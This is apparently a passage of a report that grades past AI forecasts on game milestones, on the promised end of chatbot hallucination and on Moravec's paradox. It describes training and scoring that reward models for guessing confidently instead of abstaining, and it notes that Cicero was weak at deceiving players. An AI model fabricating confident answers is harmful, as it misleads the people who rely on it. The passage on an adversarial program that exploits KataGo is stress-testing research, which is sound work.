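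The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2019, and the judges whose rulings Asterisk reports accepted that Pluribus had reached that level by then. That ruling is a little generous, because Pluribus started every hand with a full stack of chips, whereas a tournament player has to manage a stack that grows and shrinks for days. So the betting sites underpredicted poker in 2017, and the researchers got it right to the year.

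### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units.

In early 2017 Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He also gave a 60% chance that a deep-learning program would finish in the top three of the 2017 contest for StarCraft programs. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) records that the best one came fourth, so he was slightly too optimistic. The 2018 forecast was still open when he wrote that review. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. DeepMind announced the results only on 24 January 2019, so anyone judging the forecast from public information at the end of 2018 would have wrongly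 concluded that no AI system had beaten a professional.

AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games. DeepMind then set up a league in which many versions played one another, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies in a game like this, because each strategy beats one and loses to another. Each version in the league played the equivalent of up to 200 years.

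Players soon objected to the conditions. All ten games used one map and one of the game's three factions, which was not Wünsch's usual one. AlphaStar could see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. Its average speed was lower than the professionals', but in the decisive fights it made bursts of more than a thousand precise actions a minute, which no person can do. In a live game on the day of the announcement, Komincz beat a newer version that had to use the camera.

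DeepMind addressed the objections later that year with a new version of AlphaStar that used a camera view and had a tighter limit on how many actions it could take in any five seconds. It played all three factions on the public server and ranked above 99.8% of the server's active players.

Whether AlphaStar met the milestone in the researchers' survey depends on how strictly one reads it. The question asked for a system that beats the *best* players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of players, but in a large player base that still leaves many people ahead of it, including the top professionals. It also received its information as a list of units and their properties, so it never had to recognise anything in an image. A lenient grader would say that AI reached the milestone in 2019, before the median date of 2020 that Asterisk gives, while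 a strict grader would say it was late. Levermore understandably changed his mind about it. Brundage's simpler question, whether any professional would lose, doesn't have this ambiguity.

### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one hero chosen from more than a hundred. The survey didn't ask about the game, and the clearest forecast came from OpenAI. In June 2018 it said that it aimed to have its AI beat a team of top professionals that August at The International, the game's world championship, but warned that it might not succeed.

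At the championship, OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, lost both of its games, one to a Brazilian professional team and one to a group of Chinese veterans. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI's target was therefore about eight months too early, a small overprediction for a company forecasting its own work.

OpenAI Five learned almost entirely by self-play, without imitating human games, and had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years by its match against OG. The main difficulty was the length of a game, because the system had to connect decisions in the first minutes to consequences that might come half an hour later. Many researchers had doubted that ordinary trial-and-error learning could do this without a new method for long-term planning, but OpenAI found that it could at a large enough scale.

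The win came in a heavily restricted version of Dota 2. Both teams had to choose from 17 heroes, and the match excluded some items and abilities that let a player control extra units. OpenAI stopped its public matches soon afterwards without playing the full game. A 2018 forecast that AI would beat the champions at unrestricted Dota 2 within a year would have been wrong, and as far as the public record goes, AI still hasn't done it.

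### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Players need allies to win, but their allies may be lying to them.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, published a scenario of the next five years in which AI learned to play Diplomacy in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists this among the scenario's few mistakes, since AI first beat people at the game in late 2022. The AI, Meta's Cicero, played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people, scored more than twice the average, and finished in the top tenth of those who played more than once.

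The error is somewhat smaller than three years, because Kokotajlo's scenario had AI playing as well as human experts, while Cicero played against league players who had five minutes for each round of negotiation. Doing well against them is a strong amateur result, and it's hard to say when AI would have reached expert level. This is also a single forecast, by someone who expected fast progress in general.

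A program that learns Diplomacy only by playing itself can settle on habits that make no sense to human allies, so Meta used records of past games to keep Cicero's planning close to how people play. A planning component predicted what each player would do and chose moves. A language model then wrote messages to fit those moves, and filters removed the ones that didn't make sense.

In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and experienced players. Cicero usually won, but it was poor at persuading or deceiving people, which suggests that it won mainly through planning. If so, Kokotajlo underpredicted AI's progress toward winning at Diplomacy more than its progress toward negotiating like an expert.

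### A correction to "superhuman"

In all five games, people forecast whether a machine would win a match, but beating a champion turned out to be a weaker achievement than many assumed. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this for Go by training a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program far stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo despite being bad at Go. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the ring. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. Further training has so far made the weakness harder to exploit but has not removed it.

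The 2016 forecasts that AlphaGo would lose were still wrong. Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo by playing well, and he lost. Brundage gave a 90% chance that no human would win a five-game match against a similar AlphaGo in 2017, and nobody did. But it would have been harder to predict in 2016 when a Go program would have no weakness that an amateur could exploit, and a guess of ten years would not seem unreasonable now.

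### Games with little practice

The assessment changes if a system may practise only as much as a person does, or may not practise the game at all. The table compares how much practice three of the survey's milestones allowed with how much a leading system used.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 survey | Practice allowed | Practice used by a leading system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players | 2024 | About 50,000 games | 4.9 million games (AlphaGo Zero, 2017) |
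| Beat novices at half of Atari games | 2021 | 20 minutes per game | About 2 hours per game (EfficientZero, 2021) |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | No limit | About 40 years per game (Agent57, 2020) |

AI reached milestones earlier than forecast when it could practice without limit. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat a professional tester's score on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, six years before the median forecast date. Alexander still marked this milestone as unreached in 2023, and a strict judge could still consider it unmet because there are far more than 57 Atari games.

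AI missed the median date for beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. In the year of that date, EfficientZero, from researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, beat a professional tester on about half of 26 games after two hours of play, six times the permitted practice. Testers are better than novices, so it is unclear how far this result fell short. The strongest Go programs that developers have described since 2017 still trained on millions of games, and the 2024 date for Go has passed.

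AI has missed the median dates from both the 2016 and 2022 surveys for outplaying people at Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down structures with a catapult. A program must play new levels that it can't rehearse, and it has to guess how heavy and slippery the blocks are. No widely reported result has overturned the 2023 ruling that people were still better. Most entrants in the annual Angry Birds contest are small university teams, though, and nobody has spent as much on the game as DeepMind spent on Go.

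The milestone for unfamiliar games is the hardest to judge in 2026. It requires a system to play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes, and the median forecast was 2026. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 finished Pokémon Blue, which it was not built to play, but it took hundreds of hours, compared with a few dozen for a person. General-purpose models have since improved quickly at unfamiliar games, so AI may have reached this milestone roughly on time.

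### What the errors have in common

Forecasters did not consistently underpredict AI progress in games. Their forecasts were years too late for Go and up to three years too late for Diplomacy, and the betting on Libratus in poker was wrong by a wide margin. But Brundage's even odds on StarCraft were about right, and the developer's forecast for Dota was too early. The milestones for Go, Atari and Angry Birds with limited practice came later than forecast.

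Unlimited simulated practice is a better dividing line, but practice helps only when the game gives the program feedback on how it is doing. Brundage gave a 70% chance that AI would clearly beat a professional tester at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017. That happened about a year later than he forecast, even though a program could play the game as often as its developers liked. The player must make a long run of correct moves before scoring any points, so random attempts almost never succeed, which leaves the program with nothing to learn from.

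Brundage's other Atari forecasts show how much of the progress came from more practice. He expected the best median score across the standard games to reach 300% to 500% of a professional tester's by the end of 2017. It reached 434%, but the system responsible used far more computing power and far more play than earlier ones. With resources like those of 2016, the best score was 223%, which would have made his forecast wrong. He also forecast, at 70%, that a system would match an earlier program's score with a twentieth of the data, and one did. Learning from little practice was also improving, from a very low base.

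The games also differed in how much effort went into them, and the effect of effort is hard to separate from that of practice. DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta put large teams on Go, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy, partly because a win would be famous, while beating people at Angry Birds offered no such fame. The late milestones may reflect a lack of interest as much as the difficulty of learning quickly. Lack of interest is least likely to explain the delay for Atari, where many researchers have worked for years on learning from a couple of hours of play.

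## Public predictions that language models would stop making things up

Most of the people who underestimated game-playing programs were outside observers, whereas executives did much of the public forecasting about their own language models. One of their boldest claims was that the models would soon stop hallucinating. A hallucination is a fluent, confident statement that is false or unsupported, such as an invented court case or a wrong date of birth.

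### The promises and their dates

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that "LLM hallucinations will be largely eliminated by 2025" (LLMs are large language models). He was then running Inflection AI and promoting its new chatbot, Pi, in interviews such as one with Fortune (2023). He later made a vaguer forecast in *Agents of action*, that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate" in 2025. In December 2025, by then at Microsoft, he told Bloomberg (2025) that the company's tool for carrying out tasks in a web browser "doesn't always get it right". That remark was about how well the tool performs tasks, not whether it states facts correctly, so it can't settle the 2023 forecast.

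In Delhi in June 2023, Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses language models to invent recipes, asked Sam Altman what he would do about made-up ingredients. Altman said OpenAI would get the problem "to a much, much better place" and that this would take "a year and a half, two years", after which people would no longer talk about it (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*). That period ended between December 2024 and June 2025. His prediction of a "much better place" was vague and probably came true, but people were still talking about hallucination. Axios published *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) in June 2025, and that September OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) called the problem "stubbornly hard to fully solve".

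Raza Habib, the head of a start-up called Humanloop, gave the shortest deadline, telling a conference in April 2024 that researchers could solve the problem "within a year" (Royle 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*). He argued that a model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy fairly well until developers train it on people's preferences, which undoes the match. He concluded that models already had the necessary knowledge and developers only had to preserve it. This reasoning has held up better than his deadline, since models still made things up a year later.

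Bill Gates was also optimistic in 2023 that AI models could learn to tell fact from fiction "over time", but that phrase sets no deadline, so his prediction can't be judged wrong.

### The sceptics, by the same standard

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable." She argued that language models only pick plausible next words, so any correct answers are right by chance. She added that if developers made the models right more often, the remaining errors would probably be about obscure matters, where readers are least likely to notice them.

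Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that language models' errors accumulate. If each word has some fixed chance *e* of making an answer wrong, an answer of *n* words stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, a hundred-word answer is correct only 37% of the time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long held that the kind of neural network behind these models blurs facts together and needs to be combined with a different kind of system.

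None of the three gave a date or an error rate that would have proved them wrong. If they meant that models would still hallucinate at the end of 2025, they were right and Suleyman was wrong, though even occasional errors would have made that forecast true. If they meant that error rates would stay high whatever developers did, their forecast was much less accurate.

Under LeCun's mechanism, errors simply accumulate, so longer answers should be worse, but in at least one case writing more made the answer better. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which first writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered one.

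### Falling, but not eliminated

SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions that each have one right answer. OpenAI published these results for two of its smaller models:

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini (older) | GPT-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answer | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors, almost entirely because it declined to answer more often, and it got slightly fewer questions right. When it did answer, it was wrong 26 times out of 48. The questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. The results are consistent with errors "falling" but not with their being "largely eliminated".

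OpenAI adds that some models reach nearly 100% on SimpleQA. They presumably use a search engine, since OpenAI's own two models got fewer than a quarter of the questions right. A number of studies have found that search helps, but it does not help when it turns up nothing or when the mistake is one of counting or calculation.

Some models make things up far more often than others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models with questions about 200 bacterial species that do not exist. The prompt allowed "NA" as an answer, yet the models supplied made-up details 33.6% of the time. The best, GPT-5-nano, did so in 0.5% of cases and the worst, Llama-3.2-3B, in 92%. Both are small models, so size doesn't explain the gap, and their training probably matters more. The test favors cautious models, because one that always answered "NA" would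 get a perfect score.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a small, 50-question test of GPT-4o, an old model. Instructing the model to abstain when the evidence was missing cut its hallucinations to zero, but it then refused 10% of the questions it could have answered.

Nobody has a reliable overall figure for how often language models make things up in medicine. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* found 21 relevant sources, only five of which had tested anything. Those five used such different models, settings and definitions that the reviewers did not combine their results.

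Court cases don't show how often language models make things up either, because they include only the errors that somebody caught. Judges have penalised lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, beginning with a well-known New York case in June 2023, the month of Altman's forecast. Some famous examples may not involve a language model. Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, but a spokesperson told Fortune that the chatbot predated generative AI.

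### Why models invent facts

The most detailed account of why the problem persisted is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by a team of mostly OpenAI researchers. The paper treats the two stages of training separately. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to give useful answers.

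For pretraining, they compare writing a true statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. One can use the language model as the judge by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

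rate of false statements generated ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

The proof follows from the two mistakes a judge can make. If it accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability of more than 1/|E|, or twice the statement's weight in the test. If it rejects true statements that make up 10% of the text, a calibrated model must also put about 10% of its probability on statements below the threshold. True statements can account for only a little of that probability, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to false ones.

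For example, if the judge errs on 10% of statements about a subject, about 20% of what the model generates about it will be false. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The miscalibration term is usually small too, since ordinary pretraining tends to reduce it toward zero.

#### Facts seen only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Alan Turing showed that the chance that the next item will be one a sample doesn't contain is about equal to the share of items that appear in the sample exactly once. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

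This floor is informative only when the training set is very large. The exact bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the floor, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, that is almost 12 percentage points, which would lower a floor of 20% to about 8%. With a billion, it is half a point.

The result partly supports Bender, who expected the remaining errors to be in obscure matters, but it applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The minimum hallucination rate doesn't apply to such a system because it does not imitate the distribution of ordinary text. A model that imitates text faithfully will therefore hallucinate, but post-training could in principle remove the hallucinations.

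### Why post-training did not remove it

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should always guess, even at a birthday, where a random guess has one chance in 365 of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. These included SWE-bench and the hardest part of MATH, so some of the tests on which AI's progress surprised forecasters also rewarded guessing.

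They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* is above *t*. The table shows the expected score under this rule for an answer with an 80% chance of being right, and what the two OpenAI models would have scored on SimpleQA.

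| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | o4-mini, per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −201 | −56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −651 | −212 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3.) The older model scores higher than the newer one under ordinary scoring but much lower under every other rule. A model that declined every question would score 0 in every row and beat both of them from the second row down. Nobody had warned either model of a penalty, though, and a warning might have changed how often they answered.

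Altman described the same trade-off later in 2023, after his promise in Delhi. According to ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*, he said that developers could easily get models to say only what they were completely sure of, but called this "naive" because it would lose "the magic that people like so much". His account implies that developers could easily eliminate most hallucinations, but that he did not want to do it this way.

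### Objections to the explanation

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises the score on most benchmarks, but they don't show how much of any model's guessing comes from developers optimising for those scores. Other parts of training may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the automatic graders used in post-training also favour long, confident answers and often mark fluent but false ones as correct. If so, new scoring rules for public benchmarks would remove only some of the incentive to guess.

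The explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, because it puts the blame on tests that the whole field shares. Axios blamed AI companies, saying they could do more to limit hallucination but were putting speed and scale first. Altman's remark about magic suggests that customers reward confident answers too. Developers choose how to train their own models, and OpenAI made one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, that abstains far more often even though the popular benchmarks had not changed.

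Some theorists think hallucination is inevitable for more fundamental reasons, such as the limits of what any computer can calculate. Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, replies that this kind of inevitability can't explain the errors people meet in practice. A model may be bound to fail on some inputs, but so rarely that the failures don't matter to users.

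A more recent experiment bears on Habib's claim that the knowledge is already there. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small models on questions that had no answer or whose answer was missing from the supplied text. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of a reply like "I don't know". The gap between the two scores favored answering more strongly for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the models do carry information about what they can't answer. They still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

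Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to about 5% of each model's components. Those in earlier layers push toward answering, and those in later layers push toward abstaining, often too weakly. A small program trained to read these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by themselves. This supports Habib's diagnosis, though in models much smaller than the leading ones. In September 2026 researchers were still working out where the signal gets lost, which suggests why a year was too short.

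### What public promises are worth as evidence

The hallucination forecasts are a standard example of people expecting too much of AI in practice, but they are poor data because reporters and critics keep the boldest statements and forget the careful ones. O'Brien's article also quotes a careful statement from Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who was selling a chatbot too. She said that because models predict the next word, "there will be some rate" at which they get things wrong, and she was right.

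Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements, of which 42 were too optimistic. This doesn't show how often public forecasts are too optimistic, because the list doesn't count predictions that came true. It also mostly leaves out underpredictions, since a capability that arrives early misses no deadline. Rémi Coulom, for instance, guessed that Go might take ten more years, and AlphaGo won sooner. The list also counts some company goals as predictions, along with a statement in which Altman said "might".

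Predictions that hallucinations would be "fixed" or "largely eliminated" are vague enough to be graded either way. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, the market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* used Bender's "This isn't fixable" as its starting point. Its creator suggested at one point that a reputable report of a 95% reduction would count as fixed, but he also said the answer would be no if he could copy someone else's prompt and get a hallucination. A model could easily meet the first standard and fail the second.

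Suleyman, Altman and Habib also all ran companies that would gain if customers and investors believed their predictions. That doesn't make them insincere. Altman told the same audience in Delhi that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else on Earth did, and Habib thought that models could be useful even if the problem wasn't fixed. But a date given by a chief executive is partly a target and partly advertising, so it isn't equivalent to a median forecast.

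If such promises are excluded, considerably fewer overpredictions support the common view. In the scored forecasts described so far, people underpredicted company revenue and the use of AI at work, and most of their overpredictions were about other things, such as computing power and public concern. The clearest scored overprediction of practical benefit was the *AI 2027* team's estimate of how much AI would speed up research, which the team graded itself. Many of the best-known overpredictions, including those about driverless cars, came from company heads.

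Forecasters on a public prediction site were also too optimistic. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) asked whether OpenAI would cut hallucinations to a fifth of GPT-4's original rate by 30 June 2025. The question opened in the same month as Altman's forecast, and its deadline matched his "two years". In December 2024 the crowd still gave a yes an 80% chance, according to a copy of the Metaculus page. Its estimate had fallen to 10% by the time the question closed, and the answer was no. On the site's baseline scale, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100, the crowd got −85.7, about the same as a constant forecast of 72%. Most of the 65 forecasters presumably had nothing to sell, although they may have believed the companies' claims.

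That is only one question, and it asked about a large reduction. The crowd was much less confident of a complete fix. In November 2025, traders on Manifold put the chance that hallucination would be "fixed" by the end of that year at 8%. Their estimate for a fix by the end of 2028 dropped from 58% in November 2024 to 40% in February 2026, even as error rates fell.

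## Moravec's paradox as an explanation

Sales motives may explain why executives promised an end to hallucination, but not why forecasters with nothing to sell expected too little of AI at Go or competition mathematics. The best-known explanation for those errors is Moravec's paradox, the claim that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and the reverse. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

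Roboticists came to this view after their machines struggled with simple physical tasks. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems. Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

Marvin Minsky, who built a block-stacking robot at MIT with Seymour Papert, described the work in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, and even an obvious rule, such as not taking blocks from the tower to finish building it, proved complicated. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," he concluded. In a further remark reproduced on organism.earth, which bears directly on forecasting, he said that we can't trust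 our offhand judgements about which of the things we do are simple. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

### Evolution and effort

Moravec's explanation is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the parts of the nervous system that animals use to see and move. Nearly everyone has these skills and uses them without conscious effort, so we don't think of them as achievements. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. Because we reason slowly and make mistakes, we wrongly assume that the problems themselves need a lot of computation.

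Moravec compared the retina with computer-vision programs that did similar work and estimated that matching it would take a billion operations a second, the power of a leading supercomputer of the time. Scaling up to the whole brain gave an estimate of ten trillion. Computers were already far better than people at arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating π by hand to 707 digits and got everything after the 527th wrong, while a computer in 1989 produced more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

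These figures are rough. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) reports that when Moravec later scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, he got 100 trillion operations for the brain. A tenfold error makes little difference to an argument about millionfold gaps.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Epoch AI, 2024), Ege Erdil thinks that the age of a skill is not enough to explain how hard it is for computers. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds the condition that getting better at the skill must have helped animals survive and reproduce. Being good at communication brings little advantage when everyone else is bad at it.

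Erdil also argues that genes can't specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, because the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs. Evolution must instead have improved the brain's design and how it learns, and each person's brain is then trained over a lifetime. Erdil estimates that leading AI systems already match or exceed the brain in computing power and learn from far more data. He concludes that where people still do better, the brain must be using better methods, and he expects to find those in skills that have long mattered for survival.

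Erdil uses differences in human ability as a rough guide to what AI will master first. People differ little in skills that natural selection has strongly favored, which is why nearly everyone walks well. They differ enormously in their ability to do mathematical research. He therefore expects early automation of tasks where the best people far outperform the median person after equal training. In December 2024 he listed mathematics, scientific research, programming, novels and music among the early tasks, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons among the late ones.

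### The prediction and the early record

Forecasters who judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it feels to people are likely to underpredict progress on chess and examinations and overpredict progress on folding a shirt. The forecasts for MATH and MMLU fit the first pattern. The laundry milestone in the researchers' survey came later than forecast, which fits the second, though it is only one task.

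Chess does not fit Moravec's paradox. Simon expected a champion program within ten years, and it took about forty. Minsky gave a reason for such optimism in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982). Logic was clearly easy to program, so people who imagined that thinking was mostly logic expected computers to soon do whatever people used logic for. Simon also predicted in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. The pioneers overpredicted progress on both mental and physical work, and the paradox accounts only for their surprise at how hard the physical work was.

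Pinker used the paradox to forecast that machines would endanger the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. He was right about the gardeners and cooks. But firms changed the receptionist's task to suit computers, and phone menus and booking websites now do a good part of it, although they can't recognise a face or walk a visitor to a meeting. The analysts and engineers still had jobs thirty years later.

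Moravec overpredicted robots' physical skills even though he had argued that people underrate how hard those skills are. In 1991 he expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and thought some would clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients or tune up cars. He expected robots that learned from experience by 2020 and robots that reasoned like people between 2030 and 2040. No robot that could do this cooking or cleaning was on sale in 2010, and general household robots were still experimental well into the 2020s.

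Moravec had thought that the first generation of robots would need about a billion operations a second. By 2004 the robot company Seegrid was building self-navigating vehicles with roughly that much computing power on board, and Moravec rated their brainpower as equal to a guppy's. The computing power had arrived more or less on schedule, but the robots he predicted had not. His adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, had foreseen this possibility in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), where he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time could produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power.

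### Old skills that machines learned, and new ones that took decades

Object recognition is an exception to Moravec's paradox, because it is one of the oldest skills animals have and machines learned it well. Performance improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, when researchers began training deep neural networks on graphics chips. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox and no longer do. The researchers surveyed in 2016 got the date for sorting unfamiliar images about right, and by Levermore's ruling, speech transcription arrived four years earlier than they predicted. Speech is a less clear exception, because hearing is old but language is recent.

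Part of Narayanan's case supports Moravec. Narayanan says that researchers had the main ideas of deep learning by the 1980s but had to wait for graphics chips, and Moravec had argued that vision needed far more computation than anyone had. But Moravec was wrong about the method, because in 1991 he listed neural nets and massive parallelism among the fads that produce a few showcase demonstrations and then bog down, and the breakthrough in vision used both. The economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne made a similar mistake in 2013, when they expected automation to depend on whether programmers could plan explicitly for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* notes that generative AI overturned that expectation.

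Some abstract tasks, however, remained difficult for computers for decades. In 1965 Daniel Bobrow wrote a program that solved some high-school algebra problems posed in English, partly through tricks such as reading "is" as "equals". In 2021 language models still failed on the great majority of problems in the MATH benchmark. Go is as abstract as chess, but computers took almost twenty years longer to beat the best human players at it.

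Narayanan concludes that reasoning was never easy for machines. The programs that Moravec admired worked only in closed worlds with complete rules, and reasoning in law or science needs common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox itself. This objection applies more to the popular version of the paradox than to Moravec's own. He complained in 1991 that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, and he listed common sense with perception among the things computers did a million times worse than people. But most office work mixes formal reasoning with common sense, so there is no clear prediction about it even in his version.

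### Which tasks people count

Narayanan's main objection to Moravec's paradox is selection bias. Researchers often discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing football, or hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. If a hundred tasks were split evenly among these four groups, the correlation between human and machine difficulty would be zero. Without the two rarely mentioned groups, the correlation among the remaining fifty tasks would be −1.

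An earlier online post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, made the same objection and concluded that the two kinds of difficulty are "just not particularly aligned at all". One reply defended the original claim about computation, arguing that computers still lagged behind a person's instant understanding of a picture. Another argued that each kind of task has its own scale of difficulty. Within one kind, such as recognising objects, what is harder for people may nearly always be harder for machines. But each scale spans many powers of ten, and people occupy only a narrow band of it. On most scales, a computer at any given time is far above or far below that band.

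The selection problem is less damaging for forecasting than Narayanan suggests. People mostly write forecast questions about the two interesting groups, so a rule that held only for those groups could still predict forecasters' errors. It would fail on questions about tasks that are hard for everyone, such as the survey's Top 40 song.

Narayanan says that nobody has tested the paradox. *Artificial Intelligence and the Dual Paradoxes* (2025) has a section headed as a test, but it only lists examples, including surgery, plumbing and dance, and he objects to relying on such lists. Some recent benchmark papers compare difficulty for people and for models on a fixed set of tasks, and they mostly find that tasks harder for people are also harder for models.

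*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, sorts its tasks by how long a person would need. Five AI models averaged below 0.3 out of 1 on 76% of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 57% of the medium tasks, and 44% of those under half an hour. But the models scored above 0.7 on only 11% of the tasks that people would finish quickly. The human times are estimates, and the cut-off scores are arbitrary.

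*CogToM* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what other people think and perceive, found a similar result when it measured human difficulty by how often two experts agreed on an answer. Model accuracy tracked this agreement on most kinds of task, but on the "Percept" tasks the experts always agreed and the models averaged below 30%. The paper attributes this to Moravec's paradox. *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps* (2025) found that people and 21 models had different difficulty rankings for 25 image tasks. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), which draws on its writer's experience of reviewing tasks, reports that writing a simple compiler takes a student days but is now too easy for AI agents, while an interactive text menu can stop an agent completely.

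All four concern software, so they can't test what Moravec said about bodies. The two that give figures show no sign that machines and people have opposite strengths. The models' unexpected failures are on tasks that people do at a glance.

### Training data and automatic checking

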